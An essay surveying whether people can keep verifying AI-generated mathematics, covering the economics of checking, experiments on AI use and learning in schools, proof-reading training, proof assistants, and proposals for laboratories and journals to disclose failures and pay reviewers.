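For mathematics, the most important assumption is that anyone who finds an error can redo the task. This fits an accountant checking a spreadsheet, but not most people who ask for a proof. If w is 0, the formula makes the net benefit of checking negative, so a person who can't solve the problem alone never checks. But such a person could still test an answer by substitution and, if it fails, discard it or ask somebody else. The model doesn't account for results like the Jacobian counterexample, which was very hard to find but easy to check.

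### Checks that find nothing

The workers in these models know how often the AI is wrong, but real people have to learn it from experience. *"Always verify AI" trains students to trust it more, not less* argues that this experience discourages checking, though teachers hope that checking every answer will teach students to be sceptical. As models improve, the remaining errors become rarer and more plausible, so students keep making an effort and finding nothing. The habit of checking can then fade because nothing rewards it, which psychologists call extinction.

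The rewards of checking can become very rare. If 7% of answers are wrong, learners who notice 15% of errors will find about one error in every 95 answers. If 1% are wrong, they will find about one in every 670.

Some of the growing trust is justified, since one would expect to find no errors in a reliable system's answers. But students can't tell an answer without errors from one whose errors they can't see. The essay compares this with satnav, where a driver soon notices a wrong turn and loses ten minutes, whereas a wrong answer in mathematics may never be noticed.

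The essay offers no data, but research on other tasks supports parts of its argument. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* summarises older studies in which people monitored machines less well when the machines were highly reliable. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people labelling images missed a larger share of targets when targets were rarer. In one experiment where 10% of the images contained a target, they missed more than half of them, and combining several people's answers did not help because most people made the same mistake.

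In an earlier field experiment, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge job applicants by their mathematical ability (*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*). Recruiters who received better AI recommendations spent less time on the applications and judged them less accurately than those who received worse ones. Both groups knew how good their AI was, so ignorance of its error rate does not explain the difference.

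### Output that outgrows human checking

The shortage of experts to audit AI mathematics may be part of a wider problem. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that computing power keeps making AI work cheaper, while the cost of checking it depends on human time and experience. In the paper's formula, checking costs more when experts' wages are higher and when errors take longer to show up. It costs less when the checker has more experience, provided wages don't rise faster than experience does.

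They define a "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that AI can do more cheaply than people, minus the share that people can afford to check. Suppose AI can do 80 out of 100 tasks more cheaply, people can afford to check 50, and 40 are in both groups. The gap is 30 percentage points, but people can't afford to check the other 40 tasks that AI does more cheaply, so the gap can understate the problem.

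Companies may use AI for those 40 tasks anyway. They keep the savings, while others bear much of the cost of any errors. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, Murray reports that Catalini describes this as technical debt that will eventually come due.

Longer documents make the problem worse. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) models a reviewer who can check only a fixed number of claims. As documents grow, passing the check becomes weaker evidence that they are correct, especially if they contain few errors. If a document has 20 claims, one of them wrong, and the reviewer checks 10 at random, the chance of finding the error is 50%. With 200 claims and one error, it is 5%.

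Reviewers may also skip checks that need no special expertise. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) cites an analysis of 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. At least 50 contained fabricated references that the three to five expert reviewers on each paper had missed. Reviewers can easily look up one reference but rarely have time to look up all of them.

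In mathematics, however, proof-checking software has already automated part of the checking. Catalini and colleagues count a check as production rather than verification once a machine can do it, much like passing a software test. Human checking therefore looks like a permanent bottleneck partly because their definition of verification excludes whatever machines learn to check.

AI is also getting better at checking informal proofs. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes OSVerify, a checker in which one AI agent identifies possible errors and another tests whether they are real. It found an error in a number theory manuscript that three leading AI systems had missed in 12 rounds of review, and mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. A differently organised checker can therefore catch errors that others miss, but these results don't show how many it misses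 itself.

### When never checking costs little

If AI makes few enough errors, people who never check may lose very little. In the worked example, the weak checker succeeds 75% of the time by hand and 95% of the time with the better AI, while putting in less effort. The strong checker does no better. Dell'Acqua also has a model in which people's accuracy first falls as AI improves, because they put in less effort, and then recovers as the AI approaches perfection. For homework and everyday calculations, current models may already be good enough for people's accuracy to be recovering.

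How rare errors must be before checking stops being worthwhile depends on the stakes. If success and failure each mattered ten times as much to the worker, V would be 140, and checking would be worthwhile again even with an AI that succeeds 95% of the time. The strong checker would fail 2.5% of the time, and the weak checker still almost 5%. For a bridge or a drug dose, the split could persist even if AI improved a lot.

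The person who decides whether to check may also have less at stake than those who rely on the result. With the original stakes and a 95% reliable AI, the strong checker stops checking. The employer would prefer an effort of 0.75, which would raise success to about 97%. This conflict remains until AI errors become much rarer.

People also need to know whether errors are rare. In an experiment by Lijo, an AI reviewer checked financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When its instructions gave the true error rate, it caught every error. When its instructions gave a rate of 3%, it usually checked nothing, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. The experiment didn't test people, but anyone who relies on a mistaken error rate could make the same mistake.

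To be 95% confident that an AI's error rate on a given kind of task is below 0.85%, somebody has to check about 352 of its answers and find no errors. Whoever does this must be able to recognise an error.

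## Whether using AI weakens the ability to check it

Huang and colleagues model each person's abilities as fixed. If relying on AI lowered those abilities or stopped them from forming, that alone would widen the gap between people who can check AI mathematics and people who can't. Klowden and Tao report that many students already turn to AI almost immediately for their coursework, which gets them an answer but leaves them with less skill and intuition.

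Several experiments have tested indirectly whether using AI weakens the ability to check it, by measuring how well people solve problems without AI rather than how well they check answers. The two abilities are related, since people who can't solve a problem are less likely to recognise a wrong solution and can't replace it with a right one.

### Practising with a chatbot in Turkish classrooms

The best-known experiment took place at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) divided about fifty classes, with nearly a thousand students, into three groups. One practised with only textbooks and notes. Another also had GPT Base, a chat program much like ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model, GPT-4, but had the correct solution to each problem, teachers' notes on common mistakes,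 and instructions to give hints instead of answers.

In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, students practised, and then they took a closed-book exam on very similar problems without AI. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades. These are the average scores out of 100, adjusted for differences such as earlier grades:

| Group | Practice | Exam without AI |
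|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores and left exam scores almost unchanged. GPT Tutor's safeguards therefore seem to have prevented the harm, but its users learned no more than students with a textbook, despite doing far better in practice.

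GPT-4 was weak at math by today's standards. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a working paper by Bastani and colleagues, reports that GPT Base was right only 51% of the time when asked for the answers to the practice problems. But its mistakes don't seem to be the main reason for the lower exam scores. Its logical errors, by far the most common kind, lowered students' practice scores but made little difference to their scores on the matching exam problems. The researchers conclude that students relied on the chatbot and did too little of the thinking themselves. If so, a more accurate chatbot would not solve the problem, and might make copying more tempting.

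Students didn't notice the effect. Those who had used GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those who had used GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam than they had. Both programs also narrowed the spread of scores during practice but not on the exam, so a teacher who saw only the practice work would have thought the class was becoming more equal.

Huang and colleagues' model shows how such a loss could affect checking. Their strong checker succeeds 75% of the time alone and 80% with an AI that is right 65% of the time. Suppose the checker's unaided success rate falls by 17%, to about 62%. Finding an error then helps less, because the checker is less likely to correct it. The best checking effort drops from 0.68 to 0.54, and the success rate with AI drops to about 76%. So people may check less after losing skill at solving problems, even if they can spot errors as well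 as before.

The 17% figure comes from exams taken at one school right after practice. In *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026), Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, calls for more work on long-term learning.

### Giving up sooner

Checking takes patience as well as skill, and AI might reduce patience too. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave American adults fraction problems such as (5/6 − 1/4) × (3/5 + 1/10). Some people worked alone, while others had a GPT-5 assistant in a sidebar that already had the solutions. After 12 problems the assistant disappeared without warning, and everyone got three more to solve alone. They could skip problems without penalty, so the share they skipped shows how readily they gave up.

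Those who had used AI solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, compared with 74% and 11% for those who had not. The comparison was not quite fair, because the researchers had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants with AI could pass that test by copying its answers. Exclusions, including a few for inattention, removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it.

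A second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before anyone used the AI. The gap was smaller among the 585 people in the analysis. The AI group solved 71% of the problems and the others solved 77%, a small effect (Cohen's d = −0.20). The AI group skipped 10% of the problems and the others 7%, a difference that could easily be chance. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, again found that people solved less and skipped more after losing the AI.

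How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of those with access said they mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems without it. The 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI.

But people chose how to use the AI. The remaining 12%, who said they had not used it at all, solved 89% of the problems, compared with 77% for the group without AI. Both had practised under much the same conditions, so the 12% were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, although the short test at the start didn't show it. The same kind of difference could explain part of the gap between those who asked for hints and those who asked for answers.

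People seem more likely to have missed some practice or resented having to work again than to have forgotten how to multiply fractions in ten minutes. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take. They tested people immediately, so they don't know whether the effect lasts even until the next day.

### Who does the thinking

AI can also support learning. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) compared hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors and no help, with 274 participants. Only the participants given ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than those given no help, though learning gains did not differ significantly between the two kinds of hints.

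*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a more realistic test, carried out in five British secondary schools in May and June 2025. The 165 pupils, aged 13 to 15, used Eedi, an online mathematics platform. When they got the first question of a unit wrong, they received either a prewritten hint or a chat with a tutor. The tutor was either a person or LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, which asked questions to help pupils find their own mistakes. A human tutor read every message LearnLM drafted and could change it before the pupil saw it.

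After this help, 93.0% of pupils with LearnLM got the question right on their second attempt, compared with 91.2% with a human tutor and 65.4% with a prewritten hint. The next unit was a better test of learning because it covered a new topic. Its first question was answered correctly by 66.2% of pupils who had worked with LearnLM, 60.7% of those who had worked with a human tutor and 56.2% of those who had received a hint. LearnLM's advantage over human tutors was 5.5 percentage points, with a plausible range of −1.4 to 12.4, so it may have been no better.

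Human tutors supervised LearnLM, so the result is hard to apply to a pupil using a chatbot alone. The tutors approved about three quarters of the 3,617 messages with almost no changes and found only five factual errors. They stepped in most often because LearnLM kept asking questions after a pupil had lost patience. A pupil at home who lost patience could open another chatbot and ask for the answer.

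The harmful and helpful cases differ mainly in who does the thinking. An assistant that supplies the answer does the work the student would have learned from, while one that responds to an attempt leaves that work to the student. This explanation fits most of the evidence, but Fan (2026) points out in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that no experiment has established it. Researchers can assign students a program that gives hints, but they can't make those students think, and some students do check an ordinary chatbot's answers.

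Fan also describes a trial with 211 students in which access to an assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, mostly among those who had asked it to explain concepts. Major AI companies now offer learning modes meant to encourage this kind of use. Fan found no public evaluation up to mid-2026 of whether people learn more with any of them.

### Homework since ChatGPT

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) examined what students did on their own, rather than in classroom experiments where researchers decide which AI students get. The study used ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform, to compare word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require reading and moving a graph on screen.

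In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time students spent on word problems fell relative to graph problems. The drop was 31.3% in high school, 26.9% in college and 9.0% in middle school, with no detectable drop in fifth grade. On college placement tests, students also became faster at word problems when unsupervised, but not when supervised.

On supervised tests, the odds of getting a word problem right fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If students used to get 80% right, they would now get 75% right, as the odds would fall from 4:1 to 3:1. On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%, which is hard to explain except by AI use.

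This is the strongest evidence that ordinary AI use has affected what students can do alone, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The supervised result is based on 6,698 answers, and the odds could plausibly have fallen by anywhere from 2% to 44%. The researchers also couldn't see who was using AI, and the practice times and test results came from separate datasets, so they can't show that the students who rushed their practice were the ones who did worse.

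### Test scores that were already falling

International tests cover far more people but provide weaker evidence about what causes a decline. The OECD's PISA tests 15-year-olds in mathematics, reading and science. Between 2015 and 2025, average mathematics scores in OECD countries fell by 22 points, to the lowest level on record. A year of schooling corresponds to about 20 points. In other countries, scores fell by only 8 points (OECD, *The State of Global Education, according to PISA*).

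Much of this decline came before chatbots. The OECD called the fall in the 2022 results unprecedented, and pupils took those tests before ChatGPT came out in late November that year. Chalkbeat (2026) reports that in most countries the sharp falls between 2022 and 2025 followed similar ones between 2018 and 2022. Ara's *Free fall in PISA tests* puts the latest fall in the OECD mathematics average at 10 points, apparently since 2022. If so, chatbots could not have caused about 12 points of the 22-point decline.

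Education International's *New PISA report reveals decline in student performance amid chronic teacher shortage* (2026) lists excessive use of AI among the causes of the decline, along with shorter attention spans and a lack of teachers. AI may have contributed since 2022, but one would also expect the decline to continue if the older causes persisted.

PISA's figures on AI use don't settle this question. In OECD countries, 46% of students use chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. Students who use AI for schoolwork such as summarising, drafting or research score about 20 points lower in science than those who don't, but weekly users of AI for general purposes score about the same as non-users. Students who already struggle may be more likely to hand over their schoolwork to AI, so the 20-point gap doesn't show that AI lowered their scores.

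Whatever caused the decline, pupils who leave school with weaker mathematics will be less able to check a chatbot's answer, even if using chatbots doesn't weaken their mathematics further.

### A study that could settle the question

Fan argues that nobody can currently say whether AI is eroding skills across a population. AI companies have records of millions of conversations, which show what people ask for and what they get, but not what they can do afterwards without help. Controlled experiments measure that, but typically with about a thousand people or fewer, in particular settings. Schoolwork doesn't reliably show it, because a student who had AI do an assignment can hand in the same work as one who learned the material.

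The ALEKS study partly escapes this criticism, since the platform has tests built in. But most students use general chatbots, which don't test them. Fan proposes linking the two kinds of evidence for the same people:

1. Test students without AI at the start.
2. With their consent, record how they use an assistant in ordinary coursework. Classify each exchange by topic and by who did the planning, the writing, the checking and the correcting.
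3. Test them again without AI on the same topics, both immediately and after a delay, and include unfamiliar problems.
4. In a parallel experiment, randomly assign students an assistant that gives answers, gives hints, comments on their attempts or grades their attempts.

If students who delegated more to AI did worse later, even after allowing for their starting level, and the experiment had results in the same direction, that would be good evidence of harm. Fan thinks the effects will most likely vary with the task, the student's expertise and how the work is shared between student and AI.

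The study would have to be large. Fan suggests planning for effects of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, smaller than those in most trials. By a standard rule of thumb, comparing two groups takes about 16/d² people in each, where d is the effect in standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.4 takes 100 people per group, but detecting an effect of 0.1 takes 1,600, and more if students come from the same classes. Fan's tests measure whether students can solve problems. Adding a few faulty solutions for them to correct would show whether they can also check solutions.

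### Where future experts will practise

Experts learned to judge proofs largely by struggling to write their own. A supervisor would suggest an open problem that was not too hard, and a doctoral student might spend months on it. According to *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026), AI can now produce a decent result within an hour.

*Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (Koberda, 2026) distinguishes two ways of handing work to a machine. Productive offloading removes drudgery without harming the competence people need for judgement. Premature offloading hands over a task that would have built that competence. Letting AI do a long calculation may be productive for a professor who has done hundreds and premature for a student who has done none.

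Students can still learn a great deal by proving known results, but AI threatens the reward for that practice. A modest new theorem used to earn a doctorate and help its author get a job, partly because it was good evidence of skill. Koberda argues that a thesis alone no longer provides that evidence. Koberda also reports that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman stopped taking doctoral students because he worried that a conventional project might prepare them for a career that will no longer exist in recognisable form.

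Many students share this worry. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) describes an October 2026 MIT survey of 268 early-career mathematicians, mostly graduate students. About 70% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics since mid-July, and 9% said more likely. Research motivation had fallen for 77% and risen for 10%. In September, Ken Ono, who left academia for the AI company Axiom, told an audience at Berkeley that their profession might not exist when they graduated. They reacted with anger and frustration, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026).

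The survey followed a summer of startling AI results, and people who feel discouraged don't always leave mathematics. But if many do, there will be fewer experts to check AI mathematics, even if using AI harms nobody's skills. Training takes ten to fifteen years, so the shortage might not become obvious until the late 2030s.

Koberda proposes training students in two modes. They would work without AI (independent mode) whenever the aim is to build or test a skill that AI could replace, and use it freely for research (augmented mode). Examiners would rely less on the written thesis and more on its defence, where they could change one of a theorem's assumptions and ask what goes wrong. David Glickenstein, whose proposals Koberda discusses, would keep timed qualifying exams free of AI and add tasks in which students audit and correct AI-generated work. *The Dialectical Theorem* (2026), a dialogue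 about graduate training, also advises students to set aside time to work without AI and to explain mathematics to others regularly.

These ideas fit the school experiments, but those did not involve doctoral students. Koberda says it is not yet clear whether AI offers a shortcut to expertise. Perhaps the closest evidence is a small trial Fan describes, in which professional software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI help scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards and did not finish significantly faster. Experience in a field evidently doesn't guarantee learning a new part of it well with AI.

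Optimists usually point to chess, where players train with engines that no human can beat and use them to find mistakes in their own games. But these players make their own moves first, and tournaments ban engines during play, so they regularly find out how well they play without them. Similarly, Bastani and colleagues note that the US aviation regulator recommended that pilots use autopilot less so that they keep the skills they need when automation fails. Mathematicians who train with AI would need regular unaided work for the same reason.

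## What teaching can do to spread the ability to check

Most people will never train as mathematicians, so the checks they learn must fit into ordinary schooling or a few hours of practice. Several useful checks need little more than school mathematics. People can estimate how big an answer should be, substitute it back into the question, try a case simple enough to solve in their heads, or solve the problem by a second method. They can also work out what would make the claim false and look for it.

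### Testing a real wrong answer

Talkington and Molzahn gave their power engineering class a wrong answer from ChatGPT o1 that is a good test of these checks. The problem amounts to choosing two numbers so that no value between −36 and 60 is far from the nearer one. ChatGPT's answer was the two ends of the range, with a claim that nothing better was possible. That choice leaves the middle value, 12, at a distance of 48 from both.

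This answer passes substitution. ChatGPT proposed a coil with a reactance of 277.8 ohms. At 100 volts, the coil draws 100²/277.8 = 36 units of reactive power, which cancels −36. ChatGPT included this check in its answer, but the check confirms only that the design cancels the two values ChatGPT chose, not whether they were good choices.

In the simpler case where you can choose only one number, the best choice is 12, and no value is more than 48 away from it. With two numbers, the largest distance should be about half that, or 24, but ChatGPT's two numbers do no better than 12 alone.

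One better pair is enough to refute the claim that nothing better is possible. Moving both numbers inwards by 6 gives −30 and 54. The ends of the range are now 6 away and the middle is 42 away, so the largest distance drops from 48 to 42. This check takes a minute and requires no engineering. Solving the problem by a second method should give the best pair, −12 and 36, but one student who tried this got ChatGPT's answer instead.

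None of these checks would reveal that someone had asked the wrong question. In the exam, the electricity bill depended on the worst power factor, so minimising the largest distance made sense. Suppose a real customer paid according to the average instead, and the load stayed near 60 almost all the time. The "best" pair would then leave about 24 units uncancelled most of the time, while ChatGPT's pair would leave almost none. Someone would need to know the terms of the contract to notice that minimising the largest distance was the wrong goal.

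### Learning to read a proof

Longer arguments need closer reading, and a short booklet can improve it. In *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension*, Hodds, Alcock and Inglis (2014) tested a method in which students stop at each line of a proof, identify the main idea and explain why it follows from earlier lines or from what they already know. Paraphrasing the line or saying "OK, this makes sense" doesn't count. Loughborough University, where the researchers worked, estimates that the booklet takes a typical student about 20 minutes.

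For example, the proof in their first experiment uses the fact that if two numbers are each one more than a multiple of 4, so is their product. A reader might accept this after trying 5 × 9 = 45. To explain it, the reader would have to multiply out (4a + 1)(4b + 1) and get 4(4ab + a + b) + 1.

The researchers randomly assigned 76 mathematics students to receive the training or to read a text on the history of right-angled triangles. Everyone then studied the same proof and took a comprehension test. The trained students averaged 18.2 out of 28 and the others 14.2, a large difference (d = 0.95). In a second experiment, an eye tracker showed that trained students moved between lines more often, as research mathematicians do.

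The effect was smaller in a real calculus course, where 107 first-year students spent 15 minutes of a lecture on either the training or time-management advice. The trained students scored about 0.41 standard deviations higher immediately afterwards, and 0.35 higher on another proof 20 days later.

These tests measured how well students understood a proof, not whether they could find mistakes in one. The training should also help with finding mistakes if, as Hodds and colleagues suggest, students can reason correctly but often miss logical errors because they don't read thoroughly.

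The University of Oxford's *Studying independently*, a set of study-skills slides, introduces the same training and suggests more questions, such as where a proof uses each assumption. Asking this exposes the flaw in the faulty argument that Annie and John Selden showed their students, which never used the assumption that n² is a multiple of 3.

### Whether people can check without knowing the subject

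General habits like these may achieve little if people don't know the subject. Borges, Caridade and colleagues (2026), in *From ChatGPT to classroom learning*, studied 127 first-year business students in Portugal in autumn 2024. Working in 32 groups, the students used AI tools to find an integral by a method they had not yet learned. Only 15.6% of the groups got it right or mostly right, and 43.8% made significant errors. One group got different results from two apps and could not choose between them, because both looked logical.

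Their teachers then explained the method and showed them how to check an answer, for example by differentiating it. Differentiation reverses integration and is usually much easier. Suppose an app gives ln x + ln(x + 1) as the integral of 1/(x(x + 1)). Its derivative is 1/x + 1/(x + 1), which equals 3/2 at x = 1. The function being integrated equals 1/2 there, so the answer is wrong. Changing the plus sign between the logarithms to a minus corrects it.

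After the lesson, 74.2% of the groups solved the same integral correctly or mostly correctly without AI. Observers heard students using the new checks. One group noticed that differentiating its result did not give the original function, so it went back to look for the mistake.

Borges and colleagues conclude that first-year students need to know the structure of a topic before they use AI on their own. This is plausible, but their study did not test it. They had no control group, and the students were solving the same integral for the second time. The second attempt measured whether students could integrate, not whether they could check an AI's answer. To find out whether the subject knowledge or the checks mattered more, they would have had to teach some groups only one of the two.

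Research with children gives the objection some support. Hodds and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Matthews and Rittle-Johnson, in which prompts to self-explain gave no added benefit to children who were also taught the underlying concept.

The objection is only partly right. A habit of checking makes people look for errors, but which errors they can find depends on what they know. Finding a better pair of numbers than ChatGPT's took only arithmetic, but checking the integral took calculus, and noticing the wrong question would have taken knowledge of electricity bills.

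### Teaching with Lean and similar software

Proof assistants respond to each step a student writes, which no teacher has time to do for a whole class. They also make students state their assumptions and deal with every case. It is less certain whether students keep doing this on paper. *Proof Assistants for Teaching* (2025), a survey of the field, found relatively few studies of the question.

The best exam results come from a pilot at the University of Zurich, where Bottoni, Cattaneo and Saçıkara taught Lean to five volunteers over one semester (*Teaching "Foundations of Mathematics" with the Lean Theorem Prover*, 2025). The volunteers averaged 46 points in the final exam, compared with 34.9 for 52 classmates (p = 0.006). But people who volunteer for extra classes are probably keener than average, and one of the five already had a degree in informatics and experience with Lean. The researchers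 also interviewed the five volunteers and four other students and asked them to prove statements. The difference between the two groups' scores could easily have been chance.

Waterproof, a proof assistant for teaching, accepts steps in a restricted form of ordinary English, such as "Choose y := 14". *The Educational Proof Assistant Waterproof in an Introductory Proof Course* (Otte, Bos and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 active users at Utrecht University with 46 students in classes that did not use it. On a paper quiz, the active users explicitly introduced a case 4.3 times on average, and the others 2.8 times. Students who had done more Waterproof exercises did not get significantly better grades (p ≈ 0.1). Students chose whether to use the program, and two of the researchers taught the classes that had it.

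*Hazel Prover* (Keenan, Kheterpal and colleagues, 2026) describes software that teaches University of Michigan students to prove facts about computer programs. The first version did too much for them. Students could click on an expression and the software would work out the next step, and 48% said they could complete exercises by clicking randomly. On a paper exam, the class scored lower than earlier classes on almost every part of the question, and many students left the main step blank.

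The researchers then made students type out each step themselves. In the next class, only 15% said that random clicking worked, and exam scores were about as high as before the software was introduced. The comparison is weak because the two classes had only 25 and 16 students, and the second consisted of graduate students. But the result is consistent with the Turkish school experiment, in which a chatbot that gave hints did less harm than one that gave answers.

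Lean has other drawbacks in teaching, according to *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026). Students have to learn its syntax, and its tactics may solve steps that they cannot do by hand. In some exercises, much of the thinking goes into putting the question into a form that can be formalised.

Judging whether a formal statement matches the intended theorem is the part of checking that matters most for AI mathematics, but students get no practice at it if the teacher supplies the statement. *LeanTutor* (2026) describes a tutor that hides the Lean code and lets students write in ordinary language. This makes it easier to practise proofs, but students who never see a formal statement can't learn to judge one. The studies in Zurich, Utrecht and Michigan did not test this skill. Teachers could start with the Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows zero,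 and ask the class what is wrong with it.

### Prompts that slow people down

Software can also interrupt people before they accept an AI's answer. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) summarise earlier work on such interruptions. Buçinca and colleagues found that people relied less on bad AI advice if they had to consider why it might be wrong. But people often found the most effective interruptions frustrating or cumbersome. Kazemitabaar and colleagues had beginner programmers explain their reasoning before an AI gave them code, which helped prevent passive copying.

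Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's gives people something to compare it with. This works badly when both are likely to make the same mistake. In the bat-and-ball problem, someone who had already written down the wrong answer of 10 cents would take the same answer from a chatbot as confirmation.

Ghosh and colleagues tested prompts that made people question an AI's plan. The 214 participants reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to say what would happen if the most important step changed or failed. A third did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

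People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and people who imagined a change accepted it most often. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the people who just clicked. The prompts did not noticeably add to the overall workload. Participants found the question about changes more helpful even though the group that got it did worst, so users' preferences may be a poor guide to which prompts work.

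The researchers recommend a prompt that asks about assumptions, but when they adjusted for differences between people and tasks, that prompt appeared to make judgements less accurate than no prompt. The adjusted analysis also reversed which tasks were easy and which were hard, so the researchers may have swapped the labels for right and wrong judgements. If they did, the adjusted figures support their recommendation. Until someone resolves this, the experiment is weak evidence either way, and it did not involve mathematics.

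### When "always verify" becomes a ritual

Telling people to verify everything an AI produces can backfire if the checks rarely find errors. *"Always verify AI" trains students to trust it more, not less* suggests that teachers ask whether an exercise rewards checking.

Assignments with known errors reward checking. Talkington and Molzahn asked students to find each error in ChatGPT's answer, explain the principle behind it and correct it. But they used the task as an exam question, so it measured what students could already do and didn't show whether practice makes people better at finding errors. Teachers would also have to keep replacing the examples, since a newer model soon solved the problem they had used.

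If every answer in class contains an error, students may learn to reject every answer. A teacher could instead mix correct and faulty answers and reveal afterwards which were which. If three answers out of ten were faulty, a student who called all ten wrong would be right about only three. Students would practise telling correct answers from faulty ones, which the university students who asked ChatGPT about quiz problems could barely do.

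The essay's alternative to checking everything is to teach people which claims they can check for themselves and which they have to accept because of where they come from. These examples show how the two can combine:

| Claim | What a non-expert can check | What they have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The price before a 20% discount was 75 dollars | Take 20% off and compare | Nothing, if they know what the price includes |
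| This formula is the integral of that function | Differentiate it, if they know calculus | The whole answer, if they don't |
| n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 upwards | Look for an exception | That there are no exceptions, if they find none |
| The Riemann hypothesis is true | Look up who has rerun the proof, and with which kernels | The proof and the meaning of its formal statement |

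The claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n is false, but someone could test it for a long time without noticing, because the formula gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39. At n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Someone who asked what would make the claim false might try n = 41 first, because all three terms are then multiples of 41.

When people can't check a claim, they can still ask who checked it, whether the checkers would have noticed a mistake, and how reliable the source has been on similar questions. This is a more realistic lesson than "always verify", but the essay offers no evidence that students can learn it. People also need some knowledge of the subject to decide which claims they can check.

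### Preparing teachers

Teachers need these skills before they can pass them on. Lu, Čižo and Ruža (2026), in *Challenges for development of AI literacy among school mathematics teachers*, asked two teachers in Latvia and two in China how they had responded to pupils' use of AI. The teachers mostly noticed it through unusually polished homework that pupils could not explain.

In Lu and colleagues' study of four teachers, the more confident responses included asking pupils to justify answers aloud, compare methods and criticise answers from AI. Other responses relied more on bans and technical controls. The researchers worry that this difference could become a new divide among teachers if training and support remain uneven. The sample is too small to show how common either response is, and the researchers did not measure what pupils learned. Latvia has started a national programme to make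 teachers and students skilled and responsible users of AI by 2030.

Some of the methods are much harder to teach than others. Almost any lecturer could hand out the self-explanation booklet, but to set a good error-finding exercise, a teacher has to find the error unaided and judge whether the class knows enough to find it too. If only schools with strong mathematics teachers can set these exercises, the lessons could widen the gap between pupils.

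## What journals, laboratories and public bodies can do

Even with good teaching, most people will have to accept some results because somebody else has checked them. This is reasonable if they can find out who checked them, what that person examined and who paid for the work, but in 2026 they often couldn't.

### What laboratories could disclose

Kallel and El Louadi want AI companies to publish six things with their mathematical results:

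- which problems they tried and gave up on
- how they chose the problems
- what the computing cost, including failures
- how many hours people spent on formalising the results and reviewing the statements
- who reviewed the statements, and with what qualifications
- which definitions are the company's own and which come from a reviewed library

The number of failures is especially useful to people who can't check the results. Suppose a model correctly solves 300 problems, and 2% of its failures look like convincing proofs. If it tried 400 problems, 2 of its 302 apparent solutions are wrong. If it tried 4,000, 74 of 374 are wrong, or about one in five. The published papers would look much the same in both cases. A formal proof removes most of this risk, though a system that fails to prove the intended theorem may prove a weaker one that readers mistake for it.

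OpenAI has adopted part of this. It published the cost, axioms and review status of its August results, and in October it added the number of problems it had tried. Disclosure takes little work, since OpenAI already tracks most of this information, according to Kallel and El Louadi, and a program can list the home-made definitions. But outsiders can't confirm a company's count of its own failures, and a company that reports them honestly may look worse than one that does not disclose them.

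Reviewers can be more open too. Sienicki and Sienicki describe standards that ask reviewers of AI proofs to state what they examined, any conflicts of interest, how much AI helped them and what they are still unsure about. If the checking didn't go deep enough to support a verdict, the reviewer should record "verification incomplete". The form that sets out some of these requirements only appeared on 15 August, so readers can't assume that earlier reports followed it.

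### A named and paid reviewer

Kallel and El Louadi also propose a new job for reviewers, who would read a formal statement and certify that it means the same as the original question, which a kernel can't do. Reviewers would get credit and, where possible, payment. Journals that accept formalised results would require such a review and record who did it.

They write that nobody is responsible for this job yet. The vetting of the Riemann hypothesis statement came close, but it was an unusually easy case because the statement was already in Mathlib.

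Kallel and El Louadi think the right person could read the 223-line statement on Connes's conjecture in an afternoon, but might need days to certify it. If a review takes 40 hours at 100 dollars an hour (both invented figures), it costs 4,000 dollars, which is more than OpenAI spent to produce each August result. At that rate, reviewing all 372 October results would cost about 1.5 million dollars. An AI company could easily afford this, but few mathematical societies could.

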